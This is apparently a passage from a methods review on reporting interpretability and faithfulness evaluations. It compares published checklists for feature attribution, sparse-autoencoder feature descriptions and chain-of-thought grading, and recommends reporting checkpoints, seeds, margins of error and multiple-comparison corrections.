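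Heineman and colleagues also averaged scores over the final checkpoints. They used the ranking of two small models to predict which of two large models trained on the same data would do better. For the average of 30 benchmarks, the share of correct predictions rose from 68.9 to 71.3 per cent. Most gains on individual benchmarks were below one point, and several results got slightly worse. They note that averaging checkpoints reduces only one of many sources of noise.

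Sengupta and colleagues present both kinds of variation in one plot, which shows the mean and standard deviation of their drift score, ERI-M, across ten seeds at successive checkpoints. The spread between seeds was wide early in training and narrowed after about epoch 50. The same plot for a faithfulness score would show whether it plateaus, and at what level in different runs.

### What published checklists ask for

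Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution, and stress that it is not an agreed standard. Three items define the question: the model and output to be explained, what counts as a feature, and the baseline, which is the value that replaces a missing feature. Four describe the method, including its mathematical guarantees, random seeds and variance estimates. The last three cover evidence: a check that the attribution changes when the model's parameters are randomised or its training labels shuffled, at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, and any known weaknesses that apply.

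The baseline belongs on the list because it considerably affects attributions, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) notes. The paper also finds that a metric designed to lessen this problem does not entirely succeed when tested with more baselines and attribution methods.

No item calls for more than one checkpoint or training run, and the suggested stability metrics mostly concern small changes to the input. One of the two model answers describes SHAP values for a credit-risk model as exact, with no sampling error, and gives an infidelity of 0.012 without a margin of error. The SHAP values may be exact, but infidelity needs a margin of error because it is an average over random changes to the input.

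A second checklist comes from work on automated descriptions of the internal features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model. One language model writes a description of each feature, and another scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the texts, the random draw of examples, the wording of the descriptions and the model that wrote them. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder. On one metric for the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variation and the design for less than 7 per cent.

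Average scores stayed fairly steady in most conditions, but on three of the four metrics the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. A steady average faithfulness score could likewise hide large changes for individual inputs.

van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the texts, the way they sampled examples, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the descriptions and at least one measure of stability. They also propose a test: repeat the evaluation while varying one factor, and treat the scores with caution if a reliability coefficient is below 0.5 or the overlap of the top features is less than twice the chance level.

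Researchers could run this test on checkpoints, but a failure would be harder to interpret. Disagreement between random draws is noise, whereas disagreement between checkpoints may be real because the model has changed. Similarly, van der Ben and colleagues point out that disagreement between collections of text may be real, because a feature may respond only to certain kinds of text.

For chains of thought, Young recommends publishing the grader's full instructions, using at least two graders and reporting a range, such as 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. A second grader is affordable, since Sonnet judged every case for $48.99. But readers could easily mistake the range for a margin of error around one true value. The range also understates the graders' disagreement, which was far larger for the hint from a professor. It is better to give each rate separately and say what its grader counted.

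The table compares what the four sets of proposals request.

| | Sarpong and Commey | van der Ben and colleagues | Young | Elangovan and Ting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the explanation method or grader | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results from at least two methods or graders | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variation between repeated samples | Yes, where feasible | Yes | No | No |
| Several checkpoints | No | No | No | No |
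| Retrained models | No | No | No | No |

Shanklin and colleagues add a request that none of these lists contains, which is to justify the chosen specification as well as state it.

### Matching the report to the claim

How much a researcher needs to report depends on how broad the claim is. Each row in this table adds to the requirements of the rows above it.

| Claim about | What to report |
|---|---|
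| One checkpoint | Which checkpoint; explanation method; output scored; inputs; removal rule and baseline; metric and the reason for choosing it; score of a random ordering; margin of error |
| The plateau of one run | Scores at several checkpoints, their spacing, any trend, and the learning rate schedule |
| A training recipe | Scores for several seeds and the standard deviation between runs |
| A model family | Several models per family, scores before and after normalisation, and a check with a second removal rule |

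Researchers who compare many models should also correct for the number of comparisons. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold about three would appear to differ even if all the models were the same. The *evalci* library applies a standard correction across every pair, including those a researcher might leave out.

A report on a film-review classifier could fit into a short paragraph. With invented figures, it might read:

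> We scored the checkpoint in use, from step 40,000. On 2,000 held-out reviews, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.42 (95 per cent interval 0.40 to 0.44) when we replaced the top 20 per cent of tokens with the mask token. A random ordering scored 0.15. We chose comprehensiveness because users want to know which words the decision depends on. Eight earlier checkpoints with the same accuracy scored between 0.36 and 0.47, with no trend. Five retrained models scored between 0.31 and 0.49.

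To support the sentence on the plateau, the developers need to keep and score old checkpoints, which takes few resources compared with training. The last sentence requires five more training runs. Developers who cannot do these runs can leave that sentence out if they make no claim about the recipe.
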